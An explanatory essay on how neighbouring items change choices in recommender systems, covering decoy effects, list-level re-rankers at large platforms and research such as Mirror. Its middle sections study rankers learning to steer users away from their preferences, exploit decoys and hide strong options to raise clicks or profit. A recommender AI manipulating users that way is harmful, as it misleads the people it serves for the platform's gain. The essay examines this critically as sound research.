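In Tomlinson and Benson's example, people choose restaurants by price, speed and wine. Higher average prices make them care less about speed and more about wine. Steak Deluxe scores 1 for price, 0 for speed and 1 for wine, and Château Caviar scores 1, −3 and 2. With fixed weights of −1, 1 and 1, the steakhouse beats the château by two points, so 88% of diners would choose it. But both restaurants are expensive, so the weights become −1, 0 and 2. Now the château wins by two points, and 88% choose it.

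With $d$ features, the model has $d^2 + d$ parameters, however many items there are, so it has 30 for the five features in Tomlinson and Benson's hotel data. But the neighbors matter only through their averages. Two pages of flights with the same average price and duration get the same weights, even if only one page contains a decoy. Tomlinson and Benson acknowledge that their model doesn't capture effects such as compromise, which depend on how several items relate to one another.

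### Letting every item affect every score

Neural networks can learn from features without such a tight restriction. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) describes two designs. One network scores an item against each neighbor and averages the results. The other averages the items on the slate into a single description and scores each item against it. The second takes less computation because the work grows with the length of the list instead of its square.

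A small table of support scores illustrates the pairwise design. When item c is present, item a has an average score of 0.60 and item b has 0.50, so a ranks above b. Replacing c with d lowers a's average to 0.40 and raises b's to 0.55, so b ranks above a.

Many recent re-rankers use attention, the mechanism at the core of large language models. For each item, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a camera's description, it multiplies the camera's query with each neighbor's key to get a match score, then uses the logit formula to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the values. If the match scores are 2 for a rival camera, 1 for a camera bag and 0 for a kettle, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the camera's new description depends mostly on its rival. This example leaves out the camera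 itself, which attention normally includes. A final part of the network turns the new description into a predicted click rate.

Networks repeat this step over several layers, so the effect of one neighbor can depend on the others. For example, a network could learn that a decoy helps its target only if a competitor is also on the page, which the pairwise model can't represent. However, no single number in the network measures the effect of the bag on the camera. An attention weight measures how much one description draws on another, but not whether this raises or lowers the predicted clicks.

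The network may also draw on items that the shopper never saw. At Taobao, where people see only 58% of the items on a slate, Zhang and colleagues multiply each neighbor's weight by the estimated chance that the person reaches it, and then rescale. If the shopper has only a 10% chance of reaching the rival camera, its weight drops from 67% to 17%. When they gave the network the true record of what each person had seen, its accuracy at ranking clicked items above unclicked ones rose from 65.7% to 74.2%. With estimated chances, it rose only to 65.8%. Part of the larger gain may not be real, since knowing where someone stopped could also help predict where they clicked.

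A simple re-ranker scores items in their original order and then sorts them by score, but sorting changes the slate the scores were based on. Large platforms therefore often use a generator to propose several complete lists and an evaluator to predict how well each would do exactly as shown. The platform can then display the list with the best prediction.

The evaluator scores only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, though, since there are about 11 billion ways to fill six ordered slots from 50 candidates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *GoalRank* that adding more generators soon stops helping. They prove that a large enough single generator can come closer to the best possible policy than any fixed set of small generators with an evaluator, but not that a platform can train such a generator. Their training method still relies on a model of how users respond to whole lists.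 Because they assume that this model is biased, they compare lists only when the predicted difference is large enough that the bias probably doesn't change the order.

### What platforms have gained

*LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta added learned context to a short-video recommender that had mostly worked without it. The existing ranker, which scores each video alone, is kept as the "context-free predictor". A small "context-aware predictor", a network with four attention layers, then revises each prediction based on the videos already placed higher up. It reuses the descriptions that the ranker has computed, so it needs only about 10% more computing power.

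The context-aware predictor uses only the preceding videos, which suits a feed that shows one video at a time, since people can't react to a video they haven't reached. It would be a poor fit for a grid of products, where a decoy to the right of its target might matter as much as one to the left.

The context-aware predictor reduced prediction error on all the main outcomes. On Instagram Reels, the biggest improvement (1.57%) was in predicting whether the viewer would keep watching, and the improvement for likes was 0.29%. The predictor has extra layers as well as extra information, so the layers may account for some of the improvement. A better control would have the same layers with the neighbors hidden.

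Online tests are stronger evidence because they show what happens when the system builds different lists. The table compares Meta's results with those of two other recent systems, including Taobao's.

| Where | What the new system replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels | Item-level predictions with rules for variety | Viewing time +1.14%, video views +2.28% |
| Facebook Video | Item-level predictions with rules for variety | Viewing time +0.72%, video views −0.52% |
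| Taobao | A list-level evaluator | Clicks +0.70%, revenue +3.67% |
| Kuaishou | A list-level evaluator | Viewing time +0.068% |

The two Meta tests measure what a platform gains by adding learned context, while the other two measure the gain from replacing an existing list-level model with a better one. *From Generation to Consumption* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Kuaishou system. Its evaluator estimates the value of the first item, the first two items and so on, and weights each estimate by the chance that the viewer leaves at that point. The percentage gain is tiny, but Kuaishou now uses the system for all of its more than half a billion daily users.

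Srinivas and colleagues also recorded the new list and the list the old system would have shown for about 13,000 requests on Instagram. The new lists had 1% to 2% more topic variety, and their longest run of videos on one topic was over 4% shorter. Videos from creators the viewer already knew fell by 6%. The rules that space out similar videos stayed in place, so the extra variety presumably came from the new predictor, which had learned how people respond to repetition.

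In a further test on Instagram, the system kept six partial lists instead of one while building a slate. This alone raised viewing time by only 0.05%. When the system also accounted for the chance that the viewer reaches each video and the likely value of the slots still to fill, viewing time rose by 0.69%. This fits the Taobao result, where predicting how far people scroll mattered much more than modeling competition between items. Much of the value of list-level models seems to come from predicting when people will leave.

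### What the data must contain

A model can only learn the effect of neighbors if the neighbors vary, and the need for variation in slate length is easy to overlook. Suppose a platform always shows three videos, and a model adds one point to one video's score for each neighbor it has and two points to each neighbor's score. All three scores rise by two, so the predicted shares are the same as in a model without these effects. On a slate of two, however, that video would gain one point and its neighbor two, which turns an even split into 27% against 73%. No amount of data from three-video slates can distinguish the two models.

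Seshadri and colleagues prove that this problem always arises when every slate has the same size. Data on all possible slates of two different sizes is enough to solve it, unless the sizes are two items and the whole catalog. Many feeds have a fixed length, such as 20 items at Taobao and six at Kuaishou. The usual remedy is a small penalty on large parameters, which makes the model choose the smallest influences that fit the data. The penalty doesn't harm predictions for slates of the usual length, but the estimated influences partly reflect the penalty and not only how people choose.

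Slates' average features need to vary too. If a travel site always shows the same mix of cheap and expensive hotels, nobody can learn from its logs how a page's average price affects choices. For a model with $d$ features, Tomlinson and Benson show that the data must include at least $d+1$ slates whose average features differ in enough directions.

The hardest problem is that an earlier system picked the slates to suit the people who saw them. Suppose a film site has 1,000 thriller fans and 1,000 comedy fans. Thriller fans click a certain thriller 20% of the time and comedy fans 5%, whatever else is on the page. The site shows a page of thrillers to 90% of the thriller fans and 10% of the comedy fans, and a page of mostly comedies to everyone else. Both pages include that thriller.

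| Page | Thriller fans | Comedy fans | Clicks on the thriller in the log | Clicks after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly thrillers | 900 | 100 | 18.5% | 12.5% |
| Mostly comedies | 100 | 900 | 6.5% | 12.5% |

A model that can't tell the two groups apart would estimate that other thrillers almost triple the clicks on this one, even though they have no effect. This error disappears if the model has all the visitor data that the old system used to pick pages, and if similar visitors sometimes got different pages. But a ranker that always picks the top-scoring list gives similar visitors the same page, so there is very little to compare.

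The last column uses a standard correction that works if the site recorded how likely each visitor was to get each page. A visitor who had a 10% chance of seeing a page counts ten times, and one who had a 90% chance counts about 1.1 times. This correction quickly becomes impractical for whole slates. Kuaishou's re-ranker fills six slots from about 120 candidates, which allows over two trillion ordered lists. Each list would have a tiny probability of being shown, so a few visits would dominate the estimate.

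Randomizing a single slot is more practical. KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, contains videos that the platform inserted into people's feeds at random. *SurvEval* uses it to compare evaluators, and the item-level model ranks items correctly 67.8% of the time, against 69.7% to 72.4% for the four list-level models. The same data could help show more directly how a random video changes people's response to the videos after it.

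### Predicting choices without understanding them

Tomlinson and Benson came across the selection problem in a well-known survey about cars. In their model, people appeared to like trucks much more when the slate contained more trucks, and the same went for vans and station wagons. Puzzled, they looked up the original description of the survey and found that its designers had offered people vehicles similar to the one they already planned to buy. People who wanted trucks therefore got slates with more trucks, and it wasn't the trucks on the slate that made trucks appealing.

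Data from hotel searches on Expedia has a similar weakness. When more of the hotels on the page were on promotion, people were more willing to pay a high price. The promotion labels may have put people in the mood to spend, or Expedia may have shown more promotions to people with bigger budgets. Tomlinson and Benson decline to call the effect causal and suggest a randomized trial.

A survey on sushi avoids this problem because each of the 5,000 respondents ranked ten kinds drawn at random from 100. People were more averse to oily sushi when more of their ten kinds were oily ($p = 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$), so it is reasonable to believe that the menu itself changed what they wanted.

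The next table shows how well the models predicted held-out choices in the three datasets. The score is the position of the chosen item in the model's ranking, where 0 is the top and 1 is the bottom, so lower is better.

| Dataset | How people got their options | Fixed weights | Weights that shift with the slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | At random | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Hotels | From Expedia's search results | 0.386 | 0.380 |
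| Cars | To match their stated plans | 0.294 | 0.266 |

Modeling context improved prediction most where the apparent context effect came from the survey's design, and not at all where the effect was probably real. The sushi test set had only 1,000 people, however, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. For hotels, most of the improvement came from allowing for several types of customer, which lowered the score from 0.386 to 0.320 (lower is better). Adding context effects to that model lowered it only to 0.3195.

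The offline tests by Zhang and colleagues at Kuaishou contain an even clearer example. Besides their own logs, they used Amazon reviews, treating up to six products that one person had reviewed in succession as a "list". Nothing suggests that the person saw those products on one page, yet for art supplies a list-level model ranked the lists correctly 74% of the time, against 70% for an item-level model. The neighboring products probably helped because they revealed something about the reviewer's tastes or habits. So a list-level model may beat an item-level one on logged data simply because it models the person better.

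This matters when a re-ranker uses click forecasts to build different pages, because a pattern that came from the old system's choices may not hold on the new ones. It doesn't matter if the only goal is to forecast clicks on pages that the same system will keep building. On the film site, for example, a re-ranker using the model would fill pages with thrillers to get more clicks on one thriller, but its clicks wouldn't increase. The risk is greatest when a system searches for the slate the model scores highest, since the search will favor slates that the model overrates.

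Online tests catch this kind of failure if it lowers the total, but they compare whole systems. People watched more in Meta's test, but the test couldn't establish which of the learned effects were real. To check a particular effect, a researcher can swap one item in the model's input, such as the $450 flight for an irrelevant one, and note how the prediction for the $400 flight changes. That only shows what the model has learned, so the researcher then has to make the same swap at random for real visitors and see whether their response to the $400 flight changes as predicted.

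## Can a system that optimises whole lists learn to steer choices?

A model that predicts how the items shown beside a camera change its clicks can also help a platform decide which items to show there. Steering means choosing what appears beside an item because of how it changes people's choice of that item. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training a system to raise a score favors whatever arrangements raise it, and these may include ones that work as decoys.

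A system that optimises whole lists can learn to steer choices only if four conditions hold. People must respond to the items shown alongside an option, the logs must contain slates that reveal this response, the model must be able to represent it, and using it must raise the score that the system maximises. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Decoys work in some laboratory settings, but the flight experiment ruled out a large effect on one busy website. The other three conditions depend on how engineers build the system.

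### Learning which neighbors reverse a choice

In *Avoiding Undesired Choices Using Intelligent Adaptive Systems*, Konigsberg (2014) imagines a car that suggests places to stop. A hungry driver rates a restaurant 10 and a club with live music 5. The car then suggests a music festival. The driver rates the festival only 7, but thinking of it adds 15 to the club's rating, so the club now beats the restaurant by 20 to 10.

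The system keeps a table of how much each place adds to the appeal of every other place, much like the pairwise influences in Seshadri and colleagues' model. Its only data are the driver's choices, so it has to infer these numbers. If the driver picks the restaurant when the car offers only the restaurant and the club, but picks the club when the car also offers the festival, then the festival must have raised the club's appeal relative to the restaurant's by enough to reverse the driver's preference. One such comparison gives a loose bound on the festival's effect, and many of them narrow it.

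The system can use the table to search for additions that would reverse a choice. Any item that helps the club more than it helps the restaurant narrows the restaurant's lead. Konigsberg notes that an addition can fail to reverse the choice. The festival might add only 3 to the club's rating, leaving the restaurant ahead, or the driver might rate the festival itself at 30 and go there instead. Konigsberg wants to use such a system to protect people from choices they would regret, but the search works the same way for a designer who wants to sell more club tickets.

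### When a decoy is worth a slot

Even a system that knows exactly how people respond to decoys will use one only if its objective rewards doing so. We can check this with a simulation from *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), in which a traveler chooses by adding up regret, as in the earlier flight example. The traveler has four options, which we can think of as two coaches, a plane and a train. Time and price are on arbitrary scales, and lower is better for both.

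| Option | Time | Price | Chance of being chosen when shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Worse coach | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Plane | 0.1 | 0.8 | 52% |
| Train | 0.45 | 0.5 | 51% |

If option $i$ has time $h_i$ and price $m_i$, its regret on a slate $S$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} \big[\max(h_i - h_j, 0) + \max(m_i - m_j, 0)\big]$$

Its strength is $e^{-R_i}$, and choosing nothing has strength $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The shares then follow from the logit formula. (An option shown alone has nothing to regret, so in that case the simulation uses the sum of its time and price in place of the regret.)

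Suppose the page shows the coach and the plane, and the traveler looks at everything on it. The coach's regret is 0.7 because it is 0.7 slower, and the plane's is 0.6 because it costs 0.6 more. Adding the worse coach raises the plane's regret by 0.4, because the plane costs 0.4 more than the worse coach. The better coach's regret stays at 0.7 because it beats the worse one on both time and price. Adding the train instead raises the regret of the coach and the plane by about equal amounts.

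| Slate | Coach | Plane | Third option | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach and plane | 35% | 39% | – | 26% |
| With the worse coach | 33% | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| With the train | 21% | 25% | 32% | 22% |

The worse coach acts as a decoy. The plane is ahead without it, but the better coach leads by 9 points when it is included. However, 18% of travelers choose the decoy, compared with about 2% in the 1982 experiment, so the better coach's share falls slightly and regularity holds.

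If the platform values every choice equally, it should add the train, because 77.7% of travelers then choose something, compared with 75.6% if it adds the decoy. So a system that maximizes clicks won't use this decoy, even with a perfect model of the traveler.

If the coach earns $w$ for every 1 that the other options earn, the slate with the decoy is worth $0.330w + 0.426$ and the slate with the train is worth $0.213w + 0.564$. The decoy slate is worth more once $w$ exceeds about 1.18. Margins and commissions can easily differ by more than 18% between products, so an objective that counts profit could favour the decoy slate even though one that counts clicks favours the train slate.

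If $w$ rises above about 1.74, an empty slot beats the decoy, because the decoy takes some travelers from the coach. A feed with a fixed number of slots can't leave one empty, so decoys are more likely to appear there. The platform could also use a better decoy. A coach with the same price as the good one and a time of 1.5 would raise the good coach's share from 35% to 39%, which violates regularity. But the share of travelers who choose anything would fall from 74% to 71%, so again only a platform that earns extra from the coach would want it.

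So far the slate has always included the coach and the plane. If the system can fill all three slots freely, the slate that gets the most clicks is the two coaches and the train, and 83% of travelers choose one of the three. This slate leaves out the plane, which is narrowly the traveler's favorite, because the plane is so fast that the other options look slow beside it.

The simulated traveler regrets passing up only the options shown on the page, whereas real travelers know that planes exist and may look for one on another site. A system trained on the simulated traveler would therefore learn to hide good options. This result comes as much from the user model as from the objective, and a real system with a similar gap in its user model could also learn to hide good options.

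### A planner that has no use for decoys

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, describe SlateQ, a method from Google that plans slates for long-term engagement. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. Instead of a value for every possible slate, SlateQ learns $\bar{Q}_i$, the engagement that follows, now and later, if the person picks video $i$. The value of a whole slate is then

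$$Q(S) = \sum_{i \in S} P(i \mid S)\, \bar{Q}_i$$

This requires assuming that the person picks at most one video from each slate, and that what happens afterwards depends only on the video they picked.

Ie and colleagues get the choice probabilities from a logit model, which rules out decoys. Suppose a slate has value $Q$ and total strength $W$, including the strength of choosing nothing. If the system adds an item of strength $v$ and value $q$, the slate's new value is

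$$\frac{W Q + v q}{W + v}$$

This is an average of the old value and the new item's value, weighted by strength. An item that hardly anyone picks has a strength near zero, so it barely changes the average. Because of IIA, it can't change the odds between the other items either, so adding it as a decoy barely changes the value this planner calculates for the list.

A logit planner might still fill a slot with a poor item, for a different reason. Suppose its item strengths match the standalone choices in the travel example, and it must add either the worse coach or the train. It picks the worse coach once the good coach earns more than twice as much as the other options, because the train would take more travelers from the good coach. A planner using the regret model switches at 1.18 times as much. An inferior coach may therefore appear beside a profitable one just because it competes less.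 To tell whether the system is exploiting a decoy effect, an auditor would need to know how its user model's predictions for the good coach and the plane change with the third option.

SlateQ's second assumption, that videos a person passes over don't affect their later behavior, also prevents the system from learning whether poor recommendations used as decoys make people trust it less. The laboratory study in which decoys backfired in personalized lists suggests that this harm may be real. Ie and colleagues accept that unpicked items could affect people, for example by making them curious, and suggest modeling this in future work.

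The limitation lies in the user model, not the long-term planning. The sum above holds for any model in which people pick at most one item, so engineers could replace the logit model with an attention network that accounts for neighboring items. A decoy would then raise a slate's value whenever it moved people toward items with a high $\bar{Q}_i$. Finding the best slate would be harder, though. Ie and colleagues find it exactly with a linear program, which works because the logit model gives each item a single fixed strength.

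In simulations with three slots and ten candidates, exact search raised engagement by 9.7% over random slates. With the same training, sorting candidates by strength times long-term value raised it by 6.2%, and a ranker that considered only the immediate response raised it by 4.5%. A three-week live test on YouTube used the sorting method, and sessions had more engagement time than under the existing system. Because this method scored each video independently of the rest of the slate, the gain came from planning ahead rather than from how it arranged the videos.

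A recommender that plans ahead can influence users without relying on the effects of neighboring items. In Ie and colleagues' simulation, watching a video tends to strengthen a user's interest in its topic, and good videos make sessions last longer. The system learned to recommend much better videos than the short-sighted ranker did, partly because doing so can move users toward topics with better videos. This steering was good for the simulated users only because the simulation made satisfaction depend entirely on video quality.

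### Testing rankers on simulated people

Zhu and colleagues built a test framework, Mirror, to find out whether ordinary training produces steering. It first records how likely each simulated user is to click each item when it appears alone, and counts the highest-scoring items as that user's favorites. It then shows the users slates from hand-made ranking strategies, some more manipulative than others, and logs the clicks. It trains rankers on that log, lets them serve the same users, and compares what the users click with their original favorites.

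The comparison relies on the click-through rate $C$ and on the favorites' share of all clicks, $F$. Both have a baseline, marked $U$, which is the result when the same items appear in order of the user's initial preferences. Zhu and colleagues combine them into a manipulation score:

$$\text{ManiScore} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U - F}{F_U + F},\, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C - C_U}{C + C_U},\, 0\right\}\right)$$

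A score of 1 means that the order neither reduced the favorites' share nor increased clicks. The highest possible score is about 7.4.

The first experiment uses the travel options and simulates a user who always looks at the top slot, looks at the second 80% of the time and looks at the third 60% of the time. The 2022 version of *Understanding or Manipulation* gives the results for four lists in a figure.

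| Items on the list | Order | Click-through rate | Plane's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coaches and the plane | Plane first | 25.6% | 50% |
| Both coaches and the plane | Plane last | 26.4% | 24% |
| Coach, train and plane | Plane first | 26.6% | 45% |
| Coach, train and plane | Plane last | 26.6% | 21% |

(The formulas in the paper give slightly lower rates for the first two lists, 24.4% and 25.1%, but the same relative gain of about 3%.)

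Moving the plane from first to last roughly halves its share of clicks whether or not the list includes a decoy, so the drop is mostly a position effect. The decoy contributes the small rise in the click-through rate, which doesn't occur with the train. The manipulation score, measured against the lists with the plane first, is almost the same with the decoy (1.44) as without it (1.43).

This is awkward for Mirror, because Zhu and colleagues count a change in preferences as manipulation only if it also benefits the platform. By that rule, the list with the train and the plane last isn't manipulative, since it gains no clicks. Its score still exceeds 1, because the score adds the two terms and a fall in the favorites' share is enough to raise the sum above 1.

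Zhu and colleagues then trained two rankers on a hundred groups of similar travel options: DeepFM, an item-level model, and SetRank, a list-level model that uses attention. When all the training data came from a strategy that put the decoy pair on top, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM, but a lower share of them went to favorites. As the proportion of such data increased, DeepFM's results changed smoothly, while SetRank's jumped at certain points. One would expect this if SetRank had learned the decoy pattern and DeepFM could only approximate it.

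Both rankers could only order the three options that Mirror supplied, so neither could choose to add a decoy. The experiment tests whether a ranker learns to place a decoy near its target when both are already on the page, which is easier than learning to select one from a catalog.

### Steering that comes with the data

For a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues simulated clicks with a neural network trained on logs of real search sessions. The network reads a list from top to bottom, so each result can affect clicks on the ones below it. The test covered 35,000 queries with ten candidate results each. For every page, Mirror picked five of the ten at random and the ranker ordered them.

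Half of the training data came from a strategy that sorted results by the user's initial preferences. The other half came from a "greedy" strategy that tried all 120 possible orders and chose the one with the most predicted clicks. The table compares these strategies with three rankers trained on the mixture. LambdaFM has the same item-level network as DeepFM but learns by comparing pairs of results.

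| Ranker or strategy | Sees the rest of the list? | Click-through rate | Favorites' share of clicks | ManiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by initial preference | No | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | No | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | No | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | Yes | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Greedy | Yes | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

The greedy strategy got 18% more clicks than sorting by preference, but roughly 13 of its 23 clicks per hundred results went to favorites, compared with 16 of 20 for sorting. In one example, the simulated user's total interest in two results was 1.96 when the favorite came first and 2.26 when a mediocre result came first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each result looks better after a mediocre one than after an excellent one.

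SetRank got the most clicks of the three trained rankers and also predicted clicks best on held-out data. An ordinary comparison would have selected it, although a smaller share of its clicks than of DeepFM's went to favorites. Zhu and colleagues conclude that list-level models make more use of the way items influence each other, often leading people away from what they originally preferred.

The table gives this conclusion only weak support. The item-level LambdaFM has a higher manipulation score than SetRank but fewer clicks and a lower share for favorites. Zhu and colleagues rightly comment that not every departure from people's preferences benefits the platform, but this means that their main measure doesn't distinguish the list-level model. The differences between the rankers are also small, and the table has no margins of error.

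The training data seems to matter more than the type of model. Even DeepFM, which can't represent how results influence each other, gave favorites a share 9 points lower than sorting by preference did. This is probably because the greedy strategy often put mediocre results in places where they attracted clicks, and DeepFM learned to attribute those clicks to the results themselves. Because the same queries appeared in training and testing, it could then rank those results highly again.

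A system therefore needs to represent context only if it works out new arrangements. An item-level model can continue the steering that an earlier system began. If a platform replaces a manipulative re-ranker with a simple item-level model but trains the new model on the old logs, some of the old bias will remain.

### How much the simulations can prove

Zhu and colleagues write that the search experiment demonstrates that real users can be heavily manipulated. But the clicks came from a model of users, and the greedy strategy had direct access to that model. A search like this favors orders that the model overestimates. The 18% gain was measured with the same model, so some of it could be error. To find out how much, researchers would have to show the greedy orders to people.

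The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of composition. Mirror picked the five results and the rankers changed only their order, so the differences in the table mix position effects with the influence of earlier results. Neither the greedy strategy nor SetRank could drop a strong rival the way a click maximizer would drop the plane in the travel example.

Zhu and colleagues also label their mix ratio inconsistently. The ratio is the share of training data that comes from the greedy strategy, so 1 means entirely greedy data, but they later describe data with a ratio near 1 as clean and data with a ratio of 0 as purely greedy. The contradiction appears in both the 2022 version and the December 2023 revision, so it is unclear which end of the scale some findings refer to, including the claim that SetRank is the least manipulative ranker at a ratio near 1. It doesn't affect the results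 in the table, since those rankers had equal amounts of data from each strategy.

One of the affected findings concerns where rankers put the user's favorite item when they learn only from greedy data. DeepFM placed the favorite at position 2.56 on average and the least favorite at 3.47. For SetRank, both averages were 3.00, which is what randomly shuffling a list of five would produce. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that SetRank manipulates more. SetRank's order had evidently lost its connection with people's initial preferences, but that could be because it had learned a clever arrangement or because it had learned very little. The number of clicks SetRank received when trained on that data would help to decide which.

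Mirror also covers feeds that people return to for many rounds. For these feeds, it measures preference shift by comparing a user's list of favorites before and after the session, with more weight on the top of the list. A shift of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

In a simulated feed that showed one document per round for 20 rounds, one strategy always followed the user's initial interests and another planned ahead for total clicks. The planner got fewer clicks in the first nine rounds and more after that. Its click-through rate over the whole session was 38.6%, compared with 36.3% for the other strategy. Favorites received 28% of the planner's clicks and 67% of the other strategy's. A trained ranker that took recent clicks into account ended up closer to the planner than one that ignored them.

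A similar test used a user model based on logs from NetEase Games. Rankers that tracked recent clicks again got more clicks, with a smaller share going to favorites. Preference shift was 0.77 for a strategy trained purely to maximize clicks and 0.65 for one that always followed initial preferences. Most of the measured shift therefore occurred even when the system wasn't designed to change preferences, so the raw number is weak evidence of steering unless compared with that baseline.

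### From simulators to deployed systems

Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, an Adobe-led paper, that the next generation of recommenders should explicitly model human biases, including the decoy and contrast effects. They describe algorithms able to "exploit human deviations from perfect rationality", although they want both the marketer and the customer to benefit. They said that no such technology existed in industry at the time.

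List-level models have since become common on large platforms, so more deployed systems can now represent context effects, even if nobody designed them to use decoys. Whether a system could learn to place decoys depends on how it works. X's main model scores each post alone, so it could only pick up steering already present in earlier data. Meta's context-aware predictor could learn that a dull video makes the next one more appealing, much as in the search simulation. However, the feed it serves shows one video at a time, which leaves little room for decoys that depend on side-by-side comparison.

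Shopping pages are a more likely place for decoys. They show several products together, and Taobao's live test tracked revenue as well as clicks. A system that counts revenue scores higher when buyers move to more expensive products, as in the travel example where the coach earned more than the other options. But if only a minority of shoppers notice decoys, the system may learn little about decoys from its logs. It would more easily learn to leave out strong rivals, which can work even if nobody notices an inferior product.

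Zhu and colleagues' experiments show that rankers can learn to steer simulated people. They don't establish that any deployed recommender has learned to place decoys, which outsiders would find hard to check. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people from gaming them, and that companies have little incentive to publicize evidence of manipulation. Outsiders can count the inferior products on a page, as Mo and colleagues did with monitors, but the count can't show whether the system put them there for their effect on neighboring products' sales.

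## What does a person prefer if the choice depends on the list?

A recommender infers what people like from what they choose. If an item gets some of its clicks because of the items beside it, the system overestimates how much people like that item, ranks it higher and shows it more. The error then affects which items appear on the pages that produce the next round of clicks.

### How an item gets credit for its neighbors

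The simulated traveler who chose between coaches and a plane slightly prefers the plane when each option appears alone, but adding the worse coach to the page puts the good coach ahead of the plane.

| | Good coach | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being chosen when shown alone | 50% | 52% |
| Share on the page with the worse coach | 33% | 24% |
| Standalone chance that a logit model infers from that page | 57% | 50% |

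An item-level model trained on this page would learn the second row. A logit model accounts for the choices that go to rival options, but it still gets the order wrong. Without the worse coach on the page, the same calculation would give the plane 60% and the coach 57%, which is the right order. The decoy made the plane less appealing, but a model that gives each option one fixed strength can only attribute this to the plane itself.

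The error would disappear if the system later showed the good coach without the worse one. But recommenders tend to retrieve similar items together, so the two coaches may well keep appearing in the same list.

Competition between items can also mislead a system, because an item shown mostly with unpopular rivals collects more clicks than an equally good item shown with popular ones. Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, measured this with real choices among 100 educational courses. Each participant made 40 choices, seeing four courses at a time. The researchers then built two pairs of training sets. In one pair, five of the courses appeared as often as the others in one set and 3.2 times as often in the other. In the second pair, the same five courses appeared with popular rivals in one set and unpopular rivals in the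 other.

Standard recommendation models, which learn from clicks and infer which items people rejected, made large errors. Extra exposure moved the five courses up by as much as 17 places in a ranking of 50, and changing the competing courses shifted them by 8 to 10 places. Two existing correction methods cut the error from extra exposure by about a third, but none of the methods that predicted choices well made much difference to the error from competing courses.

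One model used data on which courses each person had seen and passed over, but scored every course separately. It avoided the error from extra exposure but not the error from competing courses. Only models that compared the courses within each set, such as the logit model, avoided both. A platform therefore needs to record which items appeared together, not only how often each appeared. The sizes of these errors are weak evidence about real platforms, since Krause and colleagues decided how uneven to make the exposure.

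The logit model can also predict the wrong effect of competition if people don't choose the way it assumes. Suppose people choose one item over another 88% to 12%, and a third item added to the list takes 24.5% of choices. The logit model predicts that the weak item keeps 9%. Another standard model, in which weak items lose more to competition, predicts that it keeps only 5.3%. If people choose as the second model predicts, a logit model will underrate items that often appear with strong rivals.

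Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) tested this on 500 simulated users in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*. They showed 25 items alongside others from either the most popular fifth of the catalog or the least popular fifth, and compared the rankings that models learned. When the users behaved as the logit model assumes, changing the accompanying items moved the 25 items by 1.3 places on average. With two other kinds of user, it moved them by 2.9 and 6.4 places. With a model that estimated from the data how users choose, the items moved by between 0 and 1.6 places.

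All of these simulated users had a fixed liking for each item plus random noise, so a decoy could not make them violate regularity. Correcting for rivals recovers what such users like, but it is less clear what it recovers for people whose liking for an item changes with the page.

### Judging one option at a time

Measuring how much people like each item when it appears alone, as Zhu and colleagues do in their simulations, removes the influence of the other items on the list. But people who see one option at a time can prefer the worse one.

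In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked one group of students how much they would pay for 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, another how much they would pay for 7 ounces overflowing from a 5-ounce cup, and a third to price both servings. Another experiment did the same with two dinnerware sets on clearance sale. The larger set had everything in the smaller one plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report a similar experiment on the salaries that people would offer two programmers, one with more experience and the other with better grades on a scale up to 5.

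| Option | Average offer when judged alone | Average offer when judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Programmer, 70 programs written, grades 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Programmer, 10 programs written, grades 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |

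Preferences reverse in every pair. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see that a cup is overflowing. Students know what a 4.9 means but not whether 70 programs is a lot. When the options are shown side by side, the hard-to-judge attributes become easy to compare, so they count for more.

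Even a standalone score depends on context. People who see one option compare it with whatever comes to mind, such as the size of the cup or the product's usual price range. In another of Hsee's experiments, students thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, because the scarf was near the top of its price range and the coat near the bottom. A recommender that tests products one at a time would tend to favor products that look good for their type.

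The finding about separate judgments has replicated better than the finding about joint ones. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. When people saw only one option, they again valued the lesser one more in all three experiments, although the ice cream effect was less than half its original size. People who saw both servings of ice cream still valued the larger one more, but less clearly than before, and those who saw both dinnerware sets had no clear preference. One possible reason is that the larger set's extra intact pieces were six cups and a single saucer, which some people may not want.

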